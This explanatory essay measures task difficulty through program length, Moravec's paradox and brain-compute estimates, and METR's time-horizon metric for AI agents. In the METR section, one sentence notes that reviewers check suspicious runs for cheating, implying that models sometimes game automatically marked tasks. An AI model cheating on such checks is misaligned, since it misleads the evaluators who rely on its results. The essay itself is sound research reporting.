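Program length also predicts some machine failures. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) graded number sequences by their estimated complexity, based partly on running a very large set of small programs. Models built to predict sequences became less accurate as complexity rose. Language models that had to write a formula for each sequence wrote longer and less structured formulas, until some formulas simply reproduced the sequence. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, so the result is better evidence about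 the measure than about current AI.

The measure also fails as a guide to prediction difficulty at the top of its range. Random strings have the highest *K*, but no solver can predict their next symbol better than chance, so a scale of that difficulty has to exclude them.

### How much the reference machine matters

The invariance theorem limits how far the choice of machine can change *K*. For any two universal machines *U* and *V* (machines that can run any program, given enough memory), there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

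|*K*_*U*(*x*) − *K*_*V*(*x*)| ≤ *c*

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that lets *U* run programs written for *V*. If a program prints *x* on *V*, the same program with the interpreter in front of it prints *x* on *U*. So *K*_*U*(*x*) is at most *K*_*V*(*x*) plus the length of the interpreter. An interpreter that lets *V* run programs written for *U* gives the other half of the inequality, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

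So if one string is more complex than another by over 2*c* bits on one machine, it is also more complex on the other. If *c* is 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, it is negligible for a string with a *K* of a billion bits, but hundreds of times larger than the values for the C-test's letter series, which range from 9 to 14. The theorem also cannot guarantee that the random string of 1,000 bits stays more complex than the Tower of Hanoi, because their program lengths differ by only about 440 bits. The order probably holds for ordinary programming languages, since they all have a short way to write the rule for the disks. A random string of a million bits would rank above the puzzle for any *c* up to nearly 500,000.

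A comment in the forum discussion *Computer program that aces guess next in IQ test* makes a similar point about the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11. Listing the numbers takes about ten symbols. A mathematician can describe them compactly as numbers with no smaller divisor except 1, but a program has to spell out the search for divisors, which takes more code than the list. In a language with a built-in command for primes, the rule would be shorter than the list. Similarly, a, d, g, j can have a value of 9 only on a machine that needs hardly any code to step along the alphabet, and somebody who had never learned the alphabet would see no pattern.

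For everyday tasks, the constant can be larger than the program lengths being compared. On an ordinary computer, a program that multiplies ten-digit numbers takes a few lines, while one that recognises faces may have to include a neural network. Ten million parameters of 16 bits each would take up 160 million bits. If the reference machine is a human brain, recognising a face takes something close to a single instruction. Multiplication then needs the longer program, because it has to include the school method and a table of products that takes children years to learn. The theorem allows this reversal because the interpreter would have to contain a description of the visual system.

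Strannegård and colleagues built a small version of such a machine. Its primitives are the tables for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing small numbers, together with a few rules of algebra. No expression may be longer than eight symbols, a limit that represents human working memory. The machine can work out 27 × 3 by rewriting it as 30 × 3 − 3 × 3 and then 90 − 9, but it cannot work out 67 × 89, because the intermediate expressions are too long. A task that has a short program on one machine can therefore have no program on another. The invariance theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to universal machines, and a brain without pencil and paper is not one.

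Their program, which searched for the shortest rule on this restricted machine, solved 28 of the 38 number series in an IQ test, while the mathematical packages Mathematica and Maple solved nine each. Lowering the limit to seven symbols reduced the program's score, and raising it to nine slowed the program without increasing the number of series it solved. The "correct" continuation in an IQ test is evidently the one that is simple on a human reference machine, which helps explain why such a machine works so well there.

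Program length measures a task's difficulty only relative to a stated reference machine. If a brain is as legitimate a reference machine as a computer, program length is not independent of people, and anyone can get the ranking they want by choosing a suitable machine. Recognising faces would then have no single difficulty that holds for every solver. But once the machine is fixed, the length of the shortest program is a fact, whatever anyone thinks of the task, and large enough gaps in length between tasks hold across all machines with short interpreters for one another.

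Choosing a reference machine is like choosing whether to count ENIAC's multiplications or its clock pulses, but it matters more because it can change the order of tasks by difficulty as well as the unit. Theorists usually prefer a machine with very few instructions, because it has no room for a built-in face recogniser. This convention is sensible, though what counts as "few" depends on the language used to describe the machine. A brain is the better reference machine for asking what a person would have to learn, while a computer is better for asking how much software an engineer must write.

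### Unknown programs and prior knowledge

Even with the machine fixed, no program can compute *K* for every string. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a short program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose *K* is more than a million bits. That program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the string it printed would have a *K* below a million, which is a contradiction. Researchers can show that *K* is at most some value by finding a program of that length that prints the string, but failing to find a shorter one proves very little.

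*Kt* is computable, because the time term limits how long each candidate has to run, but computing it takes a lot of computation. Hernández-Orallo's note on the C-tests cites other researchers' figure of more than two trillion program runs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (2020), Hernández-Orallo, who designed the C-test, writes that the practical adoption of some tests of this kind has been "very limited".

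A short program can exist without anyone being able to find it. If someone encrypts a million zeros with a 128-bit key, the result looks random, yet a program of a few thousand bits that contains the cipher and the key can print it. An analyst without the key would estimate the result's complexity at about a million bits. Estimates for ordinary tasks can be too high in the same way, and may fall when someone discovers a better method, even though the task has not changed.

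The largest practical gap is between blind search and the way people and AI systems look for solutions. A blind search would have to try about 10¹⁶⁸ programs of up to 560 bits before reaching the 70-character program for the Tower of Hanoi. Hernández-Orallo suggests that a scale could stop at 200 bits, since searching a space of that size without prior knowledge is already extremely challenging. Many students nevertheless find the rule for the disks in an afternoon, because they know that it often helps to solve a smaller case first, which leaves only a short search.

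Bayesian Investor repeats an argument from Hernández-Orallo's book that at least one part of intelligence needs exponentially more resources for each equal gain on an objective scale. We would expect this if every extra bit doubles the search. The doubling applies fully only to a solver that cannot reuse what it has learned or get feedback along the way. Suppose a task has two parts, each of which needs a policy of 20 bits. If the solver learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded, blind search has to cover 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. If it learns whether each part succeeded, it can search for the two parts separately and find the same policy in about two million tries.

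## Brain computation, evolution and Moravec's paradox

Recognising a face feels effortless, but a brain may carry out billions of operations to do it. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to count such operations. Moravec's paradox is the claim that what people find hard tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. It goes back to his 1988 book *Mind Children*, where he wrote that computers could fairly easily match an adult at intelligence tests or draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

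The observation came from laboratory experience. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 programs could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. About twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level but needed someone to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

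Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Because everyone has these skills, people don't find them impressive. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly, but Moravec writes in *Mind Children* that it is "not all that intrinsically difficult".

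"Intrinsically" here refers to the number of operations a task takes, which is the measure of difficulty in the computational frame. Moravec's example is the calculation of pi. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits by hand, finishing in 1873, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989, a computer produced more than a billion digits in a few months. Moravec judged that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

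### From the retina to the whole brain

To put a number on the hidden work, Moravec needed a part of the nervous system whose job engineers already knew how to do. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the calculation. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

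10⁶ detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If every cubic millimetre of nerve tissue does the same amount of computation, and the retina's computation is equivalent to 10⁹ instructions per second, then the whole brain's is equivalent to 10⁵ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The result depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the brain. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his 1988 book scaled by the number of neurons and arrived at 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Scaling by neurons would give only 10¹² with the 1998 article's round figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain.

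Moravec checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so a general-purpose computer would have to run about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second to match it. That is a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec finds it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the champion Deep Blue beat, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the check adds little support for the estimate, because nobody has measured that fraction, and one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible if the brain estimate had been ten times higher.

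The same article estimates that people do general-purpose calculation at under one instruction per second. This would explain why people find ten-digit multiplication so hard. The school method takes about 200 small steps, and a person has to do them with a brain that evolved for other purposes. On this account, how hard a task feels reflects how badly it suits the brain, and is a poor guide to how many operations it takes.

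We can make the same comparison for recognising cats. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed brain estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates that the visual cortex has roughly 1–10% of the brain's neurons, and assumes that people can recognise about ten images a second. On Moravec's total for the brain, recognising one image would then take 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations. A neural network called EfficientNet-B2 needs only about 10⁹. The comparison is inexact because the visual cortex does much more than name objects, and image networks of that period made mistakes that people would not. But even the network's count is about five million times the 200 steps of the multiplication. Measured by operations, seeing is therefore much harder than arithmetic, at least with known methods.

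A lack of computing power also helps explain why machine vision arrived so late. According to Moravec's 1998 article, a computer needs a million instructions per second to track a white line, 100 million to follow a road, and ten billion to find objects in clutter. From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second, so even a perfect program for finding objects in clutter would have run too slowly to be useful.

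Moravec's figure for the whole brain is much less secure than this ranking. Carlsmith points out that, besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion, adapts to different lighting and can signal that something expected has failed to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest a figure of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second for the retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's. The scaling factor from retina to brain can be anything from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether one uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Applying these factors to Moravec's retina figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain, and applying them to the neural network figure gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

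Carlsmith puts more weight on an estimate based on synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes on a signal 0.1 to 1 times per second. Allowing 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain.

The amount of computation the brain uses may be enough for a task without being necessary. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not how few would do. Running a system also takes much less computation than creating it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train,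 a billion times as many. Moravec's estimate covers only the computation needed to run a system.

### Erdil's version of the argument

Erdil rebuilt the argument in December 2024 with separate figures for running a brain and training one. He estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses each pass on 1 to 100 signals a second, and that each signal does about as much as one multiplication and addition in an artificial neural network. The brain therefore performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, about as many as one H100, a chip for training and running AI models. Thirty years is roughly a billion seconds, so training a brain to age 30 takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Erdil's signal rates are 10 to 100 times higher than Carlsmith's. With Carlsmith's rates and the same number of synapses, the thirty-year total would be 10²² to 10²³ operations.

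Erdil then asks how much evolution could have specified about the brain in advance. Storing the strength of every synapse at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes, although at two bits per pair it comes to 750 megabytes. On either figure, the synapse strengths hold more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome, which also has to describe the rest of the body. Erdil concludes that evolution cannot have set the individual strengths and can only have shaped the brain's layout, its way of learning and some basic instincts, so each person has to learn the rest.

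Moravec's 1998 article has an early form of this argument. An insect's genome has a few hundred million bits, enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand neurons, but the human genome has only a few billion bits, too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons.

The storage argument rules out a genome that lists the strengths one by one, but the genome could still contain a short rule that sets a great many of them, just as 70 characters of Python can print the million moves of the Tower of Hanoi. Finding out how much of human vision is inborn therefore also requires evidence from biology.

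*Mind Children* describes a billion years of experience as "encoded" in the sensory and motor parts of the brain. If Erdil is right, Moravec's explanation needs revising, because the genome is too small to pass on most of that experience as stored knowledge. Children would mainly inherit a very good method of learning to see and move.

Erdil attributes differences in performance to computation, data and algorithms. By his estimate, the leading AI systems of 2024 used at least as much computation as a brain and much more data, so wherever people still did better, the brain had to have better algorithms. The brain's algorithms are not better for every task. A language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions about them fairly accurately, which no person can do.

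Erdil expects the brain to have an advantage in skills that are old and that also made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Moravec's explanation relies mostly on how old a skill is, and Erdil considers that inadequate. Basic communication is old, for instance, but computers exchange information far faster than people can talk. Erdil explains this by arguing that being good at communication brought little benefit while everyone else was bad at it.

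The theory also assumes that evolution still had room for improvement. If natural selection had quickly found the best possible design for vision, millions of further years would have added nothing. Erdil thinks there was room because AI systems perform poorly at some of these tasks. He admits that this evidence is not decisive. It is also partly circular, because the theory is meant to explain that poor performance.

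### Variation between people as a clue

Erdil uses the same theory to explain why Moravec's paradox is surprising. People differ little in traits that have been under heavy selection for a long time. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. Erdil thinks that controlling muscles is harder than language and language is harder than chess, and that people rank them in the opposite order because they judge difficulty by such gaps.

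This lets him make predictions from human data. Among people with the same amount of training, the wider the gap between the median and the best performer, the earlier machines should take over the task. Training has to be equal because otherwise the gap might only reflect differences in practice.

Some simple cases go against the rule. Almost all adults are equally good at adding single digits, yet addition was one of the first tasks that machines automated. People vary little at it because it is simple, not because of evolution. Conversely, violin students differ widely in skill after the same number of lessons, yet playing the violin takes a great deal of dexterity. The gaps are also hard to compare across tasks, since theorems proved and running speed, for example, have no common unit. Erdil says the proxy doesn't always work well and treats it as one signal among many. It is probably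 most useful for comparing jobs of similar complexity, such as mathematical research and surgery.

### Narayanan's critique

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects both the paradox and the evolutionary explanation for it. He objects that nobody has tested the paradox, which would require a sample of tasks and a measure of how hard each one is for people and for AI. Researchers have instead relied on examples that interest them, which leaves out most tasks that are easy for both or hard for both.

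This kind of selection can produce an apparent paradox even when human and machine difficulty are unrelated. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then zero. If researchers discuss only the 200 tasks that are hard for one group and easy for the other, the correlation among those tasks is −1.

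Narayanan concludes that the paradox is really about what AI researchers find worth working on. This is a strong objection to the popular version, which covers tasks in general. It is weaker against Moravec's narrower claim that seeing takes far more computation than arithmetic, because anyone can count the operations for those two tasks without sampling others.

The essay also disputes that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs do well in closed domains like chess, where all the rules are known in advance, but fail in the real world. Reasoning about open-ended questions requires common sense, which believers in the paradox usually list among the things that are hard for AI. Narayanan suspects there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities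 it depends on.

He argues instead that AI reasoning is limited by the feedback and knowledge available. A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won each one, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on which are good. Medical reasoning is limited by existing medical knowledge. These obstacles affect people too, and are unrelated to how long ago a skill evolved.

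Finally, Narayanan argues that the paradox leads people to make bad decisions. Those who believe that reasoning is easy for machines expect superhuman AI scientists and managers soon, and may support cutting funding for human scientists to pay for AI. Those who believe that robotics is hard assume they don't need to worry yet about robots taking jobs or causing accidents. Narayanan calls this false comfort, because computer vision was also a standard example of a hard problem until the breakthrough of 2012–13. He would rather governments respond to technology that is clearly coming, such as self-driving cars, which Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago.

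### Opposed, unaligned or related?

The well-known examples support a weaker claim than the paradox. They show that a task can be easy for people and hard for a machine, but not that this is the usual pattern. Human and machine difficulty could be largely unrelated. The distinction matters in practice because someone who thinks people and machines have opposite strengths will expect them to keep working best as a team. The Go programs mentioned earlier are a counterexample, since they no longer gain from a human partner.

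Tasks of one kind could also have the same order of difficulty for people and computers, even if the order differs across kinds. A three-digit sum is easier than a thirty-digit sum for both, but a computer can do either trivially, while a person finds the first easy and the second close to impossible without paper. Finding objects in a room also gets harder for both as the room becomes more cluttered, but this task is harder for the computer. This is consistent with the puzzle experiment described earlier, in which difficulty for people and AI models matched within a type of puzzle but not across types.

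Erdil also thinks the two kinds of difficulty are related. Brains and artificial neural networks, in his view, work on fundamentally similar principles, so the same tasks should be hard for both. He thinks the correlation is hard to see because evolution is slow and improved only the skills that mattered for reproduction. If so, human and machine difficulty should agree most among tasks that are equally new to evolution, such as different kinds of mathematics, and least when we compare new tasks with old ones.

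Narayanan's distinction between open and closed domains leads to a different prediction, that the age of a skill makes no difference to how hard it is for AI. Catching a ball is an ancient skill, but it should be easy for a robot in an empty room if a machine always throws the ball the same way. Industrial robots fit this prediction. By 1991 they were already doing physical work such as spot-welding and spray-painting cars, where every car arrives in the same position.

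### How the forecasts look in late 2026

Erdil predicted that AI would relatively early automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no manual skill, and substantial parts of senior management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it takes dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but their jobs need less dexterity, so he did not count them among the most resistant to automation.

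Two years later, the order has held for the clearest cases. AI systems have produced research mathematics, including the refutations of the 3SUM and exponential time hypotheses. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said that the best coding assistants could write most of a fairly routine software change. Coding agents have taken on much larger jobs since then, but no robot has made comparable progress in plumbing.

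Robots have still improved faster than some specialists expected. Benjie Holson, a roboticist, proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of household challenges, such as frying an egg and putting it on a plate. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* reported that the company had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks by giving its latest model extra training. Holson told Scientific American that it was "wild" to see almost all of his challenges done within three months, and that he had "wildly underestimated" robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch. His surprise supports Narayanan's warning about false comfort.

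Physical Intelligence next tried to reduce the need for training on each task. Its *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that could use unfamiliar kitchen appliances and fold laundry with a new robot, although the company had no laundry data from that robot. The company calls these results the "first signs" of recombining skills to solve new problems. In October 2026, it began offering its models to other robot makers as a test service.

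Commercial robots do best in places where the work repeats. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), a robot at a laundry business worked on its own 92% of the time, and another packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. At 92%, somebody still has to step in for about five minutes of every hour. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence keeps a remote team to do this. Sales of humanoid robots are also growing. Counterpoint Research estimates, according to the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, that manufacturers shipped over 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year so far. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth.

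Household robots are at an earlier stage. Ghoshal (2026), in *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*, wrote in August that companies had only just begun promising and taking pre-orders for robots that do laundry and tidy rooms. 闫 (2026), in *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial*, reported that a company in Wuhan planned to lend 100 humanoids to ordinary households from the third quarter. The headline of Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gives a price of €26 an hour, and Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, covers a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoids for a cleaning service. A price shows that a company hopes to sell the work, but not how often the robot finishes a chore without help.

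Running a whole household is much harder than doing one chore. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that an earlier model, π0.5, had a success rate of 83% on tests resembling its training data. A robot with an independent 83% chance of success at each chore would complete ten in a row only about 16% of the time. Levine wants a robot that can take one set of instructions about meals, laundry and shopping and follow them for six months or a year. In 2025, he gave a median estimate of five years until a robot could run a house by itself.

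The forecasts are therefore doing well, but this is only weak evidence for the evolutionary theory, because other explanations predict the same order. Erdil gives the amount of training data as a second factor. Developers could train language models on the internet's text and code, but had nothing comparable for robots. Data mattered in Physical Intelligence's 2025 tests, where the share of instructions that π0.5 followed fell from 86% to 66% when it was trained without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes.

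The same problem arises when we compare two physical skills. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) observed that robots could do backflips, while many still struggled to climb stairs or grasp a glass of water. Erdil could argue that this is because climbing and grasping are ancient skills and backflips are not. Narayanan could argue instead that a backflip on a flat floor is the same every time, while stairs and glasses vary.

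Narayanan's claim about reasoning is now partly wrong. He wrote that AI reasoning able to replace human expertise in open-ended domains such as law or scientific research is "still very much unsolved". That is no longer true of research in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where a model found the faster 3SUM algorithm without human help. His explanation in terms of feedback holds up better, because a mathematician or a program can check a proof, but there is no equivalent test for a legal argument. The 3SUM result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can replace a lawyer.

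Moravec's forecasts were more accurate for computers than for robots. In 1988, he expected a $10,000 computer to reach his brain estimate of 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. Carlsmith mentions a chip that cost about that much in 2020 and can perform up to 10¹⁴. *The Universal Robot* predicted that machines with a billion operations per second would be doing chores such as cleaning bathrooms and cooking meals from about 2000 to 2010, but home robots are only now going on sale. Computers of that speed have been cheap for many years, so a lack of computing power cannot be the main reason for the delay. The amount of computation a brain uses for a skill is a poor measure of how hard it is to build a machine with that skill.

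Moravec was also wrong about common sense and conversation. He grouped common sense with perception and movement, and in 1998 he listed social interaction with hand-eye coordination among the last things humans would still do better than machines. Language models learned to hold a conversation, and acquired a good deal of common sense, mostly from text, long before any robot could tidy a house. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) includes a question, suggested by the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, about whether models that write code while robots struggle with ordinary physical tasks are an example of the paradox or a violation of what Moravec expected. They are partly both, because he described the gap between reasoning and movement, but common sense, which he grouped with movement, has proved easier for machines. Robot builders now use language models to supply common sense. Levine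 gives the example of a sign warning of a slippery floor. No self-driving car of 2009 could have worked out what might happen to somebody who walked past the sign, but a robot can now get a reasonable guess from a language model.

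## Human completion time as a measure of difficulty

We can time a person doing a task without understanding how the brain does it. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses such times in the best-known measure of difficulty based on human performance, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure. It is how long people take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

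### From timed people to a time horizon

METR starts by choosing tasks. The set it introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR researcher David Rein gives examples on episode 47 of the podcast AXRP. The easiest tasks, such as guessing from the names of a few files which one contains a password, take people a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the hardest, which takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours, is to repair a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent words).

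Each task comes with full instructions, and a program can mark the result. A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems are not a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

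METR then pays professionals, called baseliners, to do the tasks while it times them. They have about five years' relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, reports that a typical task gets about four attempts.

METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. A single very slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate.

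Next, METR runs each model on each task about six to eight times. The model works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the results of its actions. A program marks each run pass or fail, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's passes and failures. METR sets out the formula in a research note of March 2026:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

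Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the task's human completion time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The values of *h* and *β* are the ones that best match the results. Each task from a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that no family dominates the fit.

The same formula is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

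*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

When a task is as long as the horizon, the odds are 1 and the chance of success is 50%. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is *h* · (1/4)^(1/*β*).

### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

The March note gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 76 minutes. The 80% figure includes a correction for noise that raised it by 9%, so the uncorrected value is about 70 minutes. Putting 719 and 70 into the formula gives *β* = ln 4 / ln(719/70) ≈ 0.6.

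The odds of success on a four-hour task are (719/240)^0.6 ≈ 1.9, or a 66% chance. The curve gives 91% for a 15-minute task and 40% for a 24-hour one. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the 50% horizon is ten times the 80% horizon. A manager who can accept failure half the time could hand over 12-hour tasks like METR's, but one who needs an 80% success rate could hand over only tasks of up to about 70 minutes.

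The formula also gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, but that number means very little. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves, according to a METR note on the measure's limits by one of the paper's main authors.

Even the 80% and 50% horizons are not independent, because both come from a single curve with two adjustable values. As a result, better performance on short tasks can lower the 50% horizon. In the March note, METR's researcher changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and a steep curve makes such failures almost impossible, so the original fit was a shallow curve that stayed high for long tasks.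 Removing those failures allowed a steeper curve, which raised the 80% horizon and lowered the 50% horizon.

A 50% chance of success at a given length also hides large differences in how hard tasks of that length are for a particular model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If a task's human time were all that mattered, a system's repeated runs on one task would all have the same result about 60% of the time, but they actually do so 83% of the time.

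### Why METR chose time

METR wanted one scale that would cover many years of progress. An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so early models fail almost all of them and later models pass almost all of them, and comparing scores across benchmarks is a matter of opinion. Human completion time puts a question from the 2010s that takes a person a few seconds on the same scale as a programming job that takes a day. It also has an obvious meaning for employers.

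Rein also wanted to leave expertise out of the measure. The usual way to make a benchmark harder is to ask questions that fewer people can answer. By 2025, models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein suspects that the time a task takes people who already know the subject reflects something like the number of actions it requires. If so, completion time would be a better guide to why models fail at errands, though Rein calls this speculative.

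Daniel Filan, the interviewer, points out that completion time doesn't account for how many people can do a task. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation, for people who know how. The two tasks are equally hard by this measure, although far fewer people can do the second. Treating them as equal may be reasonable for a language model trained on the textbooks, but it poorly describes how hard mathematics is for people.

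METR could have measured difficulty by the share of people who succeed at a task instead of by completion time. Rein objects that this share depends heavily on who takes the test. Filan replies that completion time does too, and Rein answers that a success is more informative than a failure. A success shows that somebody can do the task in a certain time, but a baseliner may fail because METR misjudged their expertise, because they got bored, or because they gave up early to move on to a task more likely to earn them a bonus.

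Leaving out the failures still removes information about difficulty. The forum essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the curve for the baseliners' results, which gives them a success rate of only 22% on 16-hour tasks. A "16-hour task" is therefore one that took 16 hours for the people who finished it, and most people who tried probably did not finish. The essay calculates that GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. METR considers these success rates a weak guide to what people can do, because the baseliners had poor incentives to finish long tasks. Better-motivated people would presumably have done better, but it is hard to say by how much.

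Human completion time also has the advantage of predicting which tasks models can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the original paper, reports that experts' completion times strongly predicted models' success, and that recent models passed nearly all of the shortest tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this relationship more closely. They estimated each task's latent difficulty, inferred from which AI systems pass or fail it, and compared it with the logarithm of human time. Over the whole range, from seconds to more than a day, longer tasks were clearly harder for the systems. Between two and 30 minutes, however, difficulty barely increased with time, so a 25-minute task was only slightly harder than a three-minute one. An improvement from three minutes to 30 is therefore much smaller than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are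 tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

Rein admits that METR has not tried every alternative. In the original study, a rating of how "messy" a task was helped predict failure even after accounting for the task's length. But people disagree about what counts as messy. One of Rein's colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy, since all have clear instructions and a program that marks the answer.

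### The trend since 2019

The first study found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2 could only do tasks that take people a few seconds or less, and GPT-4 reached about four minutes in 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth had evidently sped up, although some of the change came from METR's choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

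*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

That slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The doubling time was about 3.6 months, which is still a tenfold increase each year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

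Even METR's staff had expected slower progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in January that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours, roughly a working week. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks of the forecast.

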